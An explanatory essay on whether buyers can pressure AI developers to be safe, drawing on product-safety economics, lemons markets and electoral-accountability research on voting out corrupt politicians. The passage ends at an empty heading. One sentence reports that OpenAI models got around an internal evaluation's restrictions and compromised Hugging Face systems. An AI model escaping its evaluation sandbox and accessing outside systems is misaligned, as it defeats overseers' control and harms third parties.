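# Can buyers choose AI developers on safety grounds?

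## How customers' choices could make AI developers safer

A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They compete for many of the same customers. Some people think this competition will make them careful, because a developer with careless safety practice would expect to lose customers to a more careful rival. Safety practice here means whatever a developer does to prevent harm: testing, safeguards in the model, computer security, monitoring of use, and decisions to delay or withhold a release. However, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that some industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

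Customers can make themselves safer by leaving a careless developer only if four conditions all hold. Developers must differ in their safety practices, so that there is a safer one to move to (difference). Customers must be able to see which developer is safer (visibility). They must have enough at stake to accept a higher price or less convenience in return for safety (stake). And they must be able to move without giving up more than they gain (ability to switch).

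The conditions affect three kinds of buyer differently. An individual pays a monthly subscription or nothing, and has little time to study a developer's security. A company can question the developer, write terms into a contract and have its own specialists study the developer's security. A public agency can do the same, and it also answers to citizens who may be harmed if the product fails. Regulators also choose on the public's behalf, though not as buyers, when they decide which products may stay on the market and on what terms.

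### Market, liability and regulation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield named three sources of pressure on a company to make its products safe: the market, liability law and regulation. Their explanation of market pressure comes from the economics of product safety. In this account, companies know how safe their products are, and customers know too, either before they buy or because they see the harm a product has done. Customers prefer safer products, so they refuse an unsafe one or pay less for it, and a company with a bad record also loses its reputation. Liability law adds the cost of lawsuits, and regulation adds rules and penalties.

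Askell and colleagues thought these pressures weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot inspect a complex model any more than they can inspect aviation software, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Companies may also misjudge the risk, and an overconfident company will underinvest in precautions without meaning to. Liability is limited because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

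Competition could then make matters worse. Suppose the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut their own safety spending. If they all do so, each ends up in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with a riskier product. A price war works the same way, except that customers benefit. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that established industries already have to pay for more of the harm they cause, because of regulation, liability and market forces. They presented the race as a pessimistic scenario that assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they acknowledged research in which late entrants often do better.

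Evidence on which tendency is stronger remains limited. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that governments launched at a 2023 summit, noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It drew instead on other industries, including early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes compromised on safety to keep fares competitive. Tsoy's theoretical paper *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that firms competing with products built on a shared model tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, while the model's provider may invest too little. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

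### What a buyer can judge

Economists call a difference between rival products vertical if all buyers would rank the products the same way at equal prices, and horizontal if their rankings would differ by taste. Much of AI safety is vertical, since nobody prefers a developer that is more likely to leak their data. But some of it is horizontal. A parent may want a model that refuses to discuss violence, while a crime novelist sees the same refusal as a fault. Competition over horizontal differences matches buyers to the products they prefer, but does not push every developer to take more care. It may even reward weaker safeguards, because some buyers, such as fraudsters who want help with a scam, prefer them.

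A second way to classify goods is by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before paying, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. With a credence good, such as a car repair, they often cannot tell even afterwards whether the work was sound. An AI model is all three, depending on which part of its safety the buyer is considering.

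| Part of AI safety | When the buyer can judge it | Who mainly bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on storing and using data | Before buying (search) | The buyer |
| Rude or abusive answers | At once, in use (experience) | The buyer |
| Outages | After some weeks of use (experience) | The buyer |
| Wrong medical or legal advice | Sometimes in use, often never (experience or credence) | The buyer and anyone who relies on the buyer |
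| Weak security around customers' data | After a leak, if the leak comes to light (mostly credence) | The buyer and the buyer's own customers |
| Safeguards against use in cyberattacks or weapons | Rarely, even after years (credence) | Third parties |
| Precautions against losing control of a model | Rarely, even after years (credence) | Potentially everyone |

The risk of a catastrophe is an extreme credence quality because a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one developer's practices carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year and another's carry a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first developer is ten times as dangerous, but it still has a 99.0 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, compared with 99.9 per cent for the second. A customer who compares their histories will most likely see no difference.

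Buyers can miss milder faults too. The second edition of the international report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. A buyer who went by friendliness and test scores could easily have picked a less reliable model. Developers know more than buyers because they see the safety problems that come up during development and the results of internal tests, much of which they do not disclose. But according to Bengio and colleagues, current testing does not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, so developers can miss them too.

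When sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, sellers of good products may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof illustrated this in 1970 with used cars. If half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to buyers, and half are bad ("lemons") and worth $4,000, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars who want at least $8,000 withdraw them, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000. Unlike the owner of a used car, an AI developer can change the quality of what it sells. If it cannot prove its care to customers, it can stay in the market and stop paying for the care they do not see.

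Credible information can stop this decline. Where sellers can prove quality cheaply, the best have a reason to do so, then the next best, until buyers can infer that sellers who disclose nothing are the worst. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this process usually stops before all sellers disclose, because they can choose to hide unfavourable information. Mandatory or third-party information has worked better in some trades. For example, prominent hygiene grades for restaurants improved kitchen hygiene and led more diners to choose the cleaner restaurants.

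Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants did tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". One group learned nothing about the systems, another saw each system's accuracy score, and a further group saw both that score and a score for the quality of the data behind the system. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid many lemons. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the lemons in the pool, though it shrank when lemons dominated. People who saw both scores avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and so did about 20 per cent worse than if they had delegated everything. These results suggest that even partial information can help buyers considerably. But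 quality in this experiment meant accuracy, and a bad choice hurt the participant's own results, so the findings are less informative about safety that protects other people.

Markets in credence goods can fail even when buyers can verify which service they received. In theory, these buyers should be able to trade with honest sellers, but *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that in earlier laboratory experiments such trade often failed to last.

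### Whose harm it is

Data leaks, bad advice and outages hurt the buyer, while cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control mostly hurt people who had no part in the sale. Economists call harm or benefit to such outsiders an externality, and a buyer has little private reason to pay to prevent the harm. Many products can harm both buyers and outsiders. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault, which put pedestrians at risk as well as the people in the cars. The cars' owners had a strong reason of their own to want good brakes. But when a court buys faulty software to assess defendants before trial, the faults are more likely to harm the defendants than the court.

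Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. They add that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Some harm can also occur without a sale. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

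The incentive to be safe almost disappears for the most extreme catastrophes. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy, but would never answer in court for a catastrophe that killed everyone. The participant also pointed out that each developer's employees are at risk from the recklessness of every other developer.

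One safeguard can protect both the buyer and the public. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that many business customers find Anthropic's model Claude harder to push past its guardrails, whether the aim is to extract company secrets or instructions for a bioweapon. A bank that pays to protect its secrets therefore also buys some protection for the public. Salesforce's clients, especially in finance and health care, pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn also found that Claude was winning companies over largely because it did better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding. The overlap between buyers' interests and the public's is also only partial, because a bank has no comparable reason to pay for precautions around a model that a developer uses only in-house.

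Liability law could give developers some incentive to prevent harm to outsiders, whatever their customers want, by making developers pay for that harm. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law is suited to this, since harm is hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. Support is growing for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody can show it was at fault. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI.

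### When a buyer switches

A simple inequality puts the four conditions together. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature. A buyer moves to the safer developer when

r × w × D > G + S

where

- D is the true difference in expected harm between the two developers, in dollars a year;
- w is the share of that difference that falls on the buyer;
- r is the share of the difference that the buyer can detect;
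- G is the advantage in capability and price that the buyer gives up by leaving the current developer;
- S is the switching cost, meaning the money, time and disruption of the move, spread over a year.

Suppose D is $100, w is 0.2, r is 0.5, and G and S add up to $15. The left side is 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 = $10, which is less than $15, so the buyer stays, even though switching would reduce expected harm to the world by $100. If something like an independent audit made the whole difference visible, r would rise to 1 and the left side to $20, and the buyer would switch. But if the buyer's stake were smaller, with w at 0.1, even full information would bring the left side only to $10, and the buyer would stay. A buyer who cares about strangers behaves as if w were higher. A regulator who counts everyone's harm sets w at 1 and, even when only half the difference is visible, would weigh $50 against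 $15 and prefer the safer developer. Poor information can mislead regulators too, and Askell and colleagues expected it to make them either too strict or too lax.

The right side of the inequality has probably been shrinking. According to Mint's *AI market rivalry is intensifying to threaten software services*, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell from over 86 per cent in 2024 to about 64.5 per cent in early 2026, and leaving became easier because rival models had caught up. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines, trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Even Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of its office software to Claude after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations. But Microsoft switched for capability, and low switching costs make it just as easy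 to leave a careful developer whose next model is late. According to Kahn, most companies in late 2025 would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, so a small lag in capability can make G large.

If D is zero, the left side is zero whatever r and w are, and no buyer will switch developers for safety reasons as long as switching takes any money or effort. Better labels and easier switching cannot help. The buyer is then like a voter who thinks every candidate is corrupt. Theories of elections distinguish selection, which means choosing the better type of candidate, from sanctioning, which means voting out a bad incumbent so that the next one behaves. Sanctioning might still be possible when the candidates are all alike, although selection is not.

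## Elections: what voters do when every candidate looks corrupt

Voters face much the same problem as customers. They can rarely watch a politician at work, they cannot cut her pay, and they can punish her mainly by replacing her. Political scientists have studied for decades whether this works when the replacement may be no better, and they have tested their answers in real elections. Hardly any comparable evidence exists on AI developers.

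*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, first published in 1999) defines A as accountable to B if A is obliged to act on B's behalf and B can reward or punish A for how A does it. Politicians, employees and chief executives all fit this definition. An AI developer meets only the second condition, because its customers can punish it by leaving, but it owes them little beyond what the contract and the law require.

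### How voters can discipline identical politicians

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) assumes that all politicians have the same abilities and the same selfish aims, and that everyone knows it. Campaign promises then mean nothing, because any winner will do what suits her once in office. Voters ignore the promises and judge the incumbent only by how well they fared under her.

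In each term of Ferejohn's model, the officeholder first learns how favourable conditions are (whether the world economy is growing, for example) and then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, her effort multiplied by the conditions, so they cannot tell a lazy politician in good times from a hard-working one in bad times. They set a standard for the result and re-elect her only if she meets it. She never does more than the standard requires. When conditions are so poor that meeting it would take more effort than the office is worth to her, she makes no effort and accepts defeat.

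The standard has to be moderate, as a small example shows. Suppose conditions are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, each unit of effort costs the politician one unit, and keeping office is worth 0.8 units more to her than losing it. If voters demand a result of 0.4, she needs to make an effort of 0.4 divided by the conditions, which is worth her while whenever conditions are 0.5 or better. Voters therefore get 0.4 half the time, or 0.2 on average. If they demand 0.7, she tries only when conditions reach 0.875, and the average falls to about 0.09. If they demand 0.1, she nearly always delivers it, but the average is again about 0.09. (Theorists have since shown that voters can do somewhat better with a standard that loosens over time than with the constant one that Ferejohn derived.)

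The challengers' only role in this model is to be available as replacements. Voters who replace a lazy incumbent get someone exactly like her, but they still gain from routinely doing so, because the successor knows she will be replaced if she is lazy too. By the same logic, customers could discipline AI developers even if the developers were all alike, as long as customers had a rule such as "leave any developer that has a serious security failure" and developers expected them to follow it.

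Ferejohn found that this kind of control is stronger when the office is worth more and weaker when a politician who loses can soon return. In a two-party system, the party that voters throw out returns as soon as its rival fails, so it has less to lose from defeat, and voters get less effort than they would with many parties. A market with a handful of leading AI developers has the same weakness, since a customer who leaves one has few alternatives and may be back within a year or two. Ferejohn also assumed that politicians do not collude. If they could agree to take turns in office and do little, the threat of replacement would no longer motivate them.

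Voters also need to agree on what they are judging. Suppose the incumbent decides how to divide the benefits of her work among voters, and each demands a certain share for his vote. She needs only a bare majority, so she serves the voters who ask for least. Those she leaves out lower their demands to be included, the others have to match them, and demands fall until everyone asks for nothing. Ferejohn's remedy was for voters to judge the incumbent by how well the whole country did. Then she can no longer play them off against one another, although each group will be tempted to vote for its own share instead.

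### Why a small difference can break the threat

Fearon replied that in Ferejohn's model, the voter's threat to remove a lazy incumbent is fragile. On election day, the voter expects the same from the incumbent as from the challenger. The threat is believable because the voter loses nothing by carrying it out, but he also has no reason to.

Now suppose the candidates differ slightly, and voters expect any challenger to produce benefits of 100 in the next term. If voters look ahead, they will re-elect an incumbent who has just done a poor job if they think she is a little more able than most and will produce 101, and vote out one who has just worked hard if they expect 99 from her. Her past effort affects the outcome only if it changes what they think of her. Voters are then selecting the candidate they expect to do best, rather than sanctioning the incumbent for her past performance. Fearon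 thought selection described elections better than sanctioning, especially where voters believe they can observe little of what politicians do.

Selection can still discipline politicians indirectly. If voters judge a politician's type from her performance, a bad politician has a reason to perform like a good one. In later models that combine selection and discipline, below-average politicians sometimes imitate above-average ones to stay in office. When politicians care enough about staying in office, nearly all of them imitate and nearly all win re-election, so the election does more to improve their conduct than to sort them. But this works only for conduct that voters can see. An AI developer that wanted to seem careful could copy a careful rival's published documents and visible safeguards without taking the precautions that buyers can't see.

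Fearon's objection is stronger for buyers than for voters. The voter in Ferejohn's model is indifferent between keeping the incumbent and replacing her. But a company that has suffered a data leak, and believes other developers are just as likely to leak data, prefers to stay because switching is costly. Its developer can predict this and so has little fear of losing the customer. The company could make its threat to leave more credible by binding itself in advance, for example with a contract that ends automatically after a breach, but it could still sign a new contract with the same developer afterwards.

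### When rivals are alike because they compete

The economist Harold Hotelling explained in 1929 why competitors often resemble each other. If two shops stand at 30 and 70 metres on a 100-metre street, and customers are spread evenly along it and walk to the nearer shop, each shop gets half of them. The first shop can then move to 60 metres and win everyone up to the 65-metre mark. The second then moves just to the other side of the first, and they continue until both stand in the middle. In 1957 Anthony Downs applied the idea to parties, which move towards the voter in the middle of the political spectrum because the party closer to that voter wins. This is at most a tendency. For instance, American legislators from opposite parties vote very differently even when they represent the same state.

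If rivals can become alike because they compete, their sameness does not prove that competition has failed. Corruption is a vertical difference, unlike position on a street, which is a horizontal one. Pavão's essay on corruption in Brazil's democracy, *Corrupção, eleições e uma democracia para realistas*, calls it a valence issue, the political scientist's term for such a difference. If voters could see corruption perfectly and nothing else divided them, every party would have to be honest to survive, and the honest parties would look as much alike as a set of thoroughly corrupt ones.

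The same ambiguity affects D, the term for the difference in expected harm between two AI developers in the inequality for when a buyer switches. D is zero when both are careless, and also when each has matched the other's precautions for fear of losing customers. A buyer cannot tell which has happened by comparing the two developers. He needs to know how careful they are in absolute terms, for instance by comparing their security with that of banks or airlines, and whether a newcomer who took more care would win customers from them.

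### Why voters may keep a party they know to be corrupt

In 1993 the game theorist Roger Myerson proposed an explanation for why corrupt politicians keep winning even if voters everywhere dislike corruption. In his model, voters may reject an honest candidate on the ballot even when everyone knows the candidate is honest. A common explanation is that voters feel they have no alternative, but as the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why Rational Anticorruption Voters Might Not Support the Anticorruption Candidate* (2014) points out, this leaves unexplained why there is none.

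In *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, Myerson (1999) restates the model with four parties. L1 and L2 favour a Left policy, and R1 and R2 favour a Right policy. L1 and R1 are old and corrupt, while L2 and R2 are new and clean. About half the voters prefer each policy, and all dislike corruption. The table gives invented payoffs for a left-wing voter who cares more about corruption than about policy.

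| Winner | Value of the policy to a left-wing voter | Cost of corruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (Left, clean) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| R2 (Right, clean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 (Left, corrupt) | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| R1 (Right, corrupt) | 0 | −15 | −15 |

This voter would rather see the clean party of the other side win than the corrupt party of his own. But suppose the country elects a single winner, and everyone expects the usual contest between L1 and R1. His vote matters only if it breaks a tie. If the chance of a tie between L1 and R1 is 1 in 1,000, a vote for L1 is worth 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 to him, because it may keep out R1. If the chance of a tie that involves L2 is 1 in a billion, a vote for L2 is worth at most 25 divided by a billion, which is practically nothing, so he votes for L1. Every other left-wing voter reasons the same way, the right-wing voters do the same with R1, and a corrupt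 party wins.

In another equilibrium, everyone votes for the clean parties because they expect everyone else to do the same. All the voters prefer this outcome, but past elections lead them to expect that others will keep voting for the old parties. Moving to the better outcome takes a leader who can coordinate the voters, and their current leaders profit from the present arrangement. In this example, better information about corruption would not help by itself, because the voters already have it and still need to know that enough others will switch.

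The trap depends on the voting rules. Under approval voting, where voters may support as many parties as they like, a left-wing voter can add a vote for L2 without giup a vote for L1. Once all left-wing voters do this, they no longer need L1. Under proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, a vote for L2 puts slightly fewer corrupt legislators in parliament and leaves the balance between Left and Right unchanged. Myerson's original analysis, *Effectiveness of Electoral Systems for Reducing Government Corruption*, found that corrupt parties could not win seats in any equilibrium under these two systems, while the ordinary rule of one vote and one winner was only partly effective.

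Myerson later doubted his conclusion about proportional representation. Parties have to form a government after the election, and corrupt parties may compromise on almost any policy to avoid sharing power with a party that would end their profits. If so, a small honest party has little influence, and a vote for it is wasted again. Myerson saw some advantage in two large parties, because either could gain by earning a better reputation for honesty, as long as they did not collude. This partly conflicts with Ferejohn's preference for many parties.

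### What happens when voters learn about corruption

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to pick municipalities by lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. It published some audits before the municipal elections of October 2004 and others afterwards. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared the two groups in a 2008 paper. Among mayors whose audits recorded two cases of corruption, publication before the vote reduced the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The reduction was about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news. Radio also helped mayors whose audits found no corruption.

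These results are the best evidence that information can make voters act, but later experiments mostly failed to reproduce them. EGAP, a network of governance researchers, coordinated seven randomised trials planned for six countries. The teams gave voters information about their politicians' performance before an election, and registered their joint analysis plan before seeing the data. In 2019 Thad Dunning and colleagues reported finding no evidence overall that typical non-partisan information campaigns changed how people voted.

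*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) pools many earlier experiments and finds that corrupt candidates lose about 32 percentage points in surveys, where people choose between hypothetical candidates, and about zero in field experiments, where they vote in real elections. Some voters in field experiments never read the leaflets they are given, which may explain part of the gap. But people also want to give researchers the respectable answer, and they lose nothing by rejecting a hypothetical candidate. EGAP's *The Effect of Informing Voters About Incumbent Malfeasance in Brazil* reports both kinds of experiment on the same question in Pernambuco. Respondents condemned a hypothetical mayor who had misused funds, but similar news about their real mayor made no measurable difference to their votes. There is the same reason to doubt a survey in which customers say they would leave a careless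 AI developer.

One reason for the weak response is that voters often already expect the worst. EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations* reports that voters in Mexico had a pessimistic but accurate view of how local governments misused funds. Being told about the misuse did not change their beliefs on average, and the incumbent party's vote share rose by 3 percentage points. It may be that bad news hurts an incumbent when it is worse than voters had assumed, and can even help when it is less bad than they had assumed.

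Brazil's audits may have worked better because they came from a federal body, gave specific findings about one mayor, and did not suggest that the challenger had done the same. Radio could also have eased the coordination problem Myerson described, because people who hear about a scandal on the local station can assume that many of their neighbours heard it too, while people who receive a leaflet do not know whether their neighbours have read it.

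### Is it the lack of an honest alternative?

In *Corruption as the Only Option* (2018), Pavão uses evidence from Brazil and elsewhere to argue that voters who believe corruption is everywhere see no difference between candidates on it, so they choose on other grounds, such as policy or public services. Elections would then do least to control corruption where it is most common. If politicians see that voters have given up on the issue, they have less reason to be honest, which confirms what the voters believed. Customers could likewise conclude that there is no point in comparing AI developers on safety when several of them have security incidents at about the same time.

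Agerberg, in *The Lesser Evil*, tested the idea with a survey experiment in Spain that varied whether respondents had a clean candidate to choose. When they had one, they punished the corrupt candidate even if he was very appealing in other ways. When all the candidates were corrupt, they were much more willing to accept one who faced accusations, even though they could easily have chosen nobody. Surveys exaggerate how strongly people punish corruption, so the size of the punishment in this study is probably a poor guide to real elections. The contrast between the two situations is more informative, because the wish to look respectable should affect people's answers in both.

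Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Corruption performance voting and the electoral context* uses post-election surveys from many countries and finds that people who perceive a lot of corruption are most likely to punish the government if they believe that replacing it would make a difference. Voters without a party loyalty were also more likely to punish it. However, a survey experiment in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay did not support Pavão's argument. Telling people that corruption was widespread did not make them more lenient towards a corrupt candidate, but telling them that the corruption brought side benefits did. A general statement that corruption is common may be less discouraging than a ballot with no honest candidate, which would reconcile these results with Agerberg's, but nobody has settled this.

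Voters also weigh honesty against other things they want. In another Spanish experiment, Breitenstein (2019) found that partisanship influenced the vote as much as corruption did, even when the information about corruption was highly credible. People were more forgiving of candidates from their own party and those with a strong economic record. So voters may still choose a corrupt candidate over an honest one who belongs to the wrong party or seems less able to run the economy.

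When voters lose faith in every candidate, some stop voting. Before Mexico's 2009 local elections, Alberto Chong and colleagues distributed leaflets in 12 municipalities telling residents how much public money their local government had spent improperly. News of serious corruption reduced turnout and votes for both the incumbent party and its challengers, and it weakened people's attachment to the party they had supported. Rivera, Seira and Jha (2026), in *Apex Corruption Erodes Democratic Values*, combine a field experiment with evidence from 17 countries and find that exposing corruption among top politicians lowers turnout, trust and support for democracy. These effects were largest when the news came close to an election or concerned incumbents whom people had thought honest. The equivalent in the AI market would be customers giving up on AI products altogether, which would hurt careful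 and careless developers alike.

Other voters keep voting politicians out without getting better ones. U4's *Accountability deficit*, a study of 262 national elections in 63 democracies between 2000 and 2018, found that most legislators win re-election in countries where people perceive little corruption, and that most lose where people perceive a lot. The pattern holds after controlling for how rich the countries are. This is a correlation, and anger at corruption is only one possible cause of it. But it shows that corruption can persist where incumbents often lose, which casts doubt on the hope that a credible threat of dismissal will by itself keep identical politicians honest.

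### How far the comparison with AI holds

In applying Myerson's model to AI, a party's policy corresponds to a product's capability and price, and corruption to poor safety practice. A software company that needs the best coding model is like the left-wing voter, and the developer of that model is like L1. The company would prefer an equally good model from a more careful developer. If there is none, it has to give up either capability or safety, and the Spanish experiments suggest that many people in this position put up with the fault.

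The comparison fails partly because a market has several winners. A bank that buys from a small, careful developer gets that developer's product whatever other banks do, so its choice isn't wasted as a vote for L2 is. A weaker version of the trap can still arise because models are expensive to build. If customers expect a careful developer to stay small, they may also expect it to run short of money and fall behind, and their reluctance to buy from it would help make that happen. They could escape as voters do under approval voting, by keeping their first supplier and adding the careful developer as a second.

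Punishment is also less effective when there can be several winners. A corrupt mayor who loses an election no longer controls the town's money, but a careless developer that loses half its customers still serves the other half. Myerson drew a related distinction between Hotelling's shops and an election. Each shopper cares where his own shop is, so two shops in different places can serve shoppers better than two side by side, while every voter is subject to the winner's policy. AI is like the shops in how well a product writes code, but more like the election in the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control, because a customer who chooses the most careful developer can still be harmed by the least careful one. Customers cannot remove that developer by majority vote.

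Influence is also much less equal in a market than in an election. One company with a contract worth $12 million a year brings in as much revenue as 50,000 people paying $20 a month for a chatbot. Ferejohn's incumbent could satisfy a bare majority and neglect everyone else, and a developer may be able to do the same with far fewer customers, by giving the largest ones the data security they ask for. But this inequality also has an advantage, because a very large customer knows that the developer will notice if it leaves and doesn't have to wait for others to go first, whereas a single voter almost never decides an election.

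The gap is widest for people who are not customers. In Myerson's model every voter bears the same share of the cost of corruption, so everyone who suffers from it can also punish it. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought an AI product, and so has no business to take elsewhere. She can vote for a government that promises stricter rules, if that government can regulate the developer, but she has to use the same vote for taxes, schools and every other issue.

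A developer losing customers to a safer rival can also cut its price to win them back, while a candidate can't legally pay people for their votes.

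## Economic models of firms that compete on safety

Being able to cut prices also affects how similar rival firms want to be. Hotelling's two shops end up side by side if customers care only about how far they have to walk. But if the shops sell the same goods and can change their prices, neighbouring shops will undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so each has a reason to locate further away. In *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, Shaked and Sutton (1982) worked out how firms respond to this price competition when their products differ vertically, meaning in quality.

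In one model, firms decide whether to enter the market, then choose their product's quality, and finally set prices, anticipating at each step how the later ones will go. Buyers can see every product's quality, but their incomes differ, so some will pay more than others for the better product. If incomes vary moderately and entry costs are small, exactly two firms enter, choose different qualities and make a profit.

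A simplified version with invented numbers shows why they differ. Suppose two developers can make their products as safe as they like at no cost. There are 2,400 buyers, and the most they would pay for the safest possible product is spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. If both developers offer that product, a price war leaves neither with any profit. If the second developer instead offers a product that each buyer values at 57 per cent as much, the first can charge $25 and sell to 1,400 buyers. The second charges about $7 and sells to 700, and the other 300 buy neither. The first earns $35,000 a month and the second $5,000. If the second made its product safe enough for buyers to value it at 90 per cent as much as the first's, its profit would fall to about $2,250 and the first developer's to about $10,000, because they would have to compete harder on price.

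The second developer therefore offers less safety than it could, even though safety costs nothing. It would rather be the safer developer, which earns seven times as much, but once its rival is safer, it earns the most by staying well behind. *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) likewise notes that the seller of the better product has an absolute advantage over its competitor.

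If buyers can see how safe each product is, at least one developer has a reason to be safer than the rest, and buyers who care about safety will have a safer product to choose. But another developer has a reason to remain less safe and sell cheaply to people who care less about safety or have less money. That may be acceptable when the buyer bears the harm, as with a cheaper car that has fewer airbags. It is much worse when the harm falls on outsiders, because the less safe product still has 700 buyers and can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

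If buyers cannot see safety, the first developer cannot charge $25 for it. The two products look the same, so the price war returns and neither developer can recover what it spends on safety. Both then have a reason to do no more on safety than the law or their own principles require, and to differ in ways buyers notice, such as speed or writing style.

### Companies that build on one developer's model

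Buyers play a smaller role in three 2026 models of AI competition. Tsoy considers a single developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to run a customer-service chatbot. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each company separately over a fee. Each company then decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the companies decide how much to sell, which determines their prices.

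When a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays for it with a fine or a damaged reputation. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. Tsoy adds the cost of accidents to the other costs of production, so a safer company is simply one with lower costs. With two companies, each one's profit before it pays for its own safety training is

profit = M × q², where q = (2 − γ − 2c + γd) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

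Here

- M is the number of consumers;
- q is the amount the company sells to each consumer;
- c is the company's own cost per unit, including accidents and the developer's fee;
- d is its rival's cost per unit;
- γ (gamma) measures how easily one company's product can replace the other's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

Costs are on a scale where 1 is the most that any consumer would pay. Suppose there are 1,000 consumers and both companies have a cost of 0.5 per unit. If the products are close substitutes, with γ at 0.9, each company sells 0.55 ÷ 3.19 = 0.172 units per consumer and earns 1,000 × 0.172² = 29.7. If one company then reduces its accident costs so that its total cost per unit falls to 0.4, it sells 0.75 ÷ 3.19 = 0.235 units per consumer and earns 55.3. The table compares these results with those for poor substitutes.

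| | Close substitutes (γ = 0.9) | Poor substitutes (γ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's profit when both costs are 0.5 | 29.7 | 51.7 |
| Profit of the company that cuts its cost to 0.4 | 55.3 (up 86%) | 77.2 (up 49%) |
| Profit of its rival, still at 0.5 | 20.8 (down 30%) | 49.4 (down 4%) |

The safer company's profit rises by about 25.5 in both cases, which is a much larger percentage increase when the products are alike. At a γ of 0.5, it rises slightly less, by 24.2. Customers switch more readily between similar products, so a cost advantage wins more of them, but the companies also have to charge less and so earn less from each customer. These effects nearly cancel out, so a company would pay about the same for a safety programme whether or not its product resembled its rival's in other ways.

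Product similarity matters more to the company that falls behind on safety, which loses 30 per cent of its profit when the products are close substitutes and only 4 per cent when they are not. If AI products become more alike in capability, the reward for being safer may therefore increase little, but the penalty for being less safe should increase, provided that accidents cost the company responsible.

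The rival's loss also explains why these companies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose the safety programme costs 20. With close substitutes, a company gains by buying it, because its profit before paying for the programme rises by 25.6. But the rival loses 8.9, so the two together gain only about 17, which is less than the programme costs. By Tsoy's formula, if doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, two companies with close substitutes use about 35 per cent more of this data than would maximise their joint profit. With poor substitutes, they use about 5 per cent more.

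Investment that is excessive from the companies' point of view may still be too little for everyone else. If one also counts what consumers gain from lower prices, two companies in this model always invest too little, although three companies with close substitutes can invest too much. This wider measure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The number of companies has a different effect from the similarity of their products. As more companies enter, each sells less and has less reason to pay for its own safety training.

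The developer's safety training, by contrast, helps every company that uses the model, so the developer has a reason to do more as its customers multiply. With enough customers, it may do so much that they do no safety work of their own. But it receives only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may still do too little. The companies would gain by paying it together to do more, but each bargains alone, and one that paid for a safer model would also be paying for its competitors' safety. Tsoy suggests that a government subsidy to the developer could help.

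All the pressure toward safety in this model comes from the cost of accidents. Consumers respond to prices and never compare the companies' safety, so an accident that nobody traces to its source adds no pressure. Because there is only one developer, the companies that depend on it can do without its AI model but cannot switch to a safer one.

### When to release a product that may be unsafe

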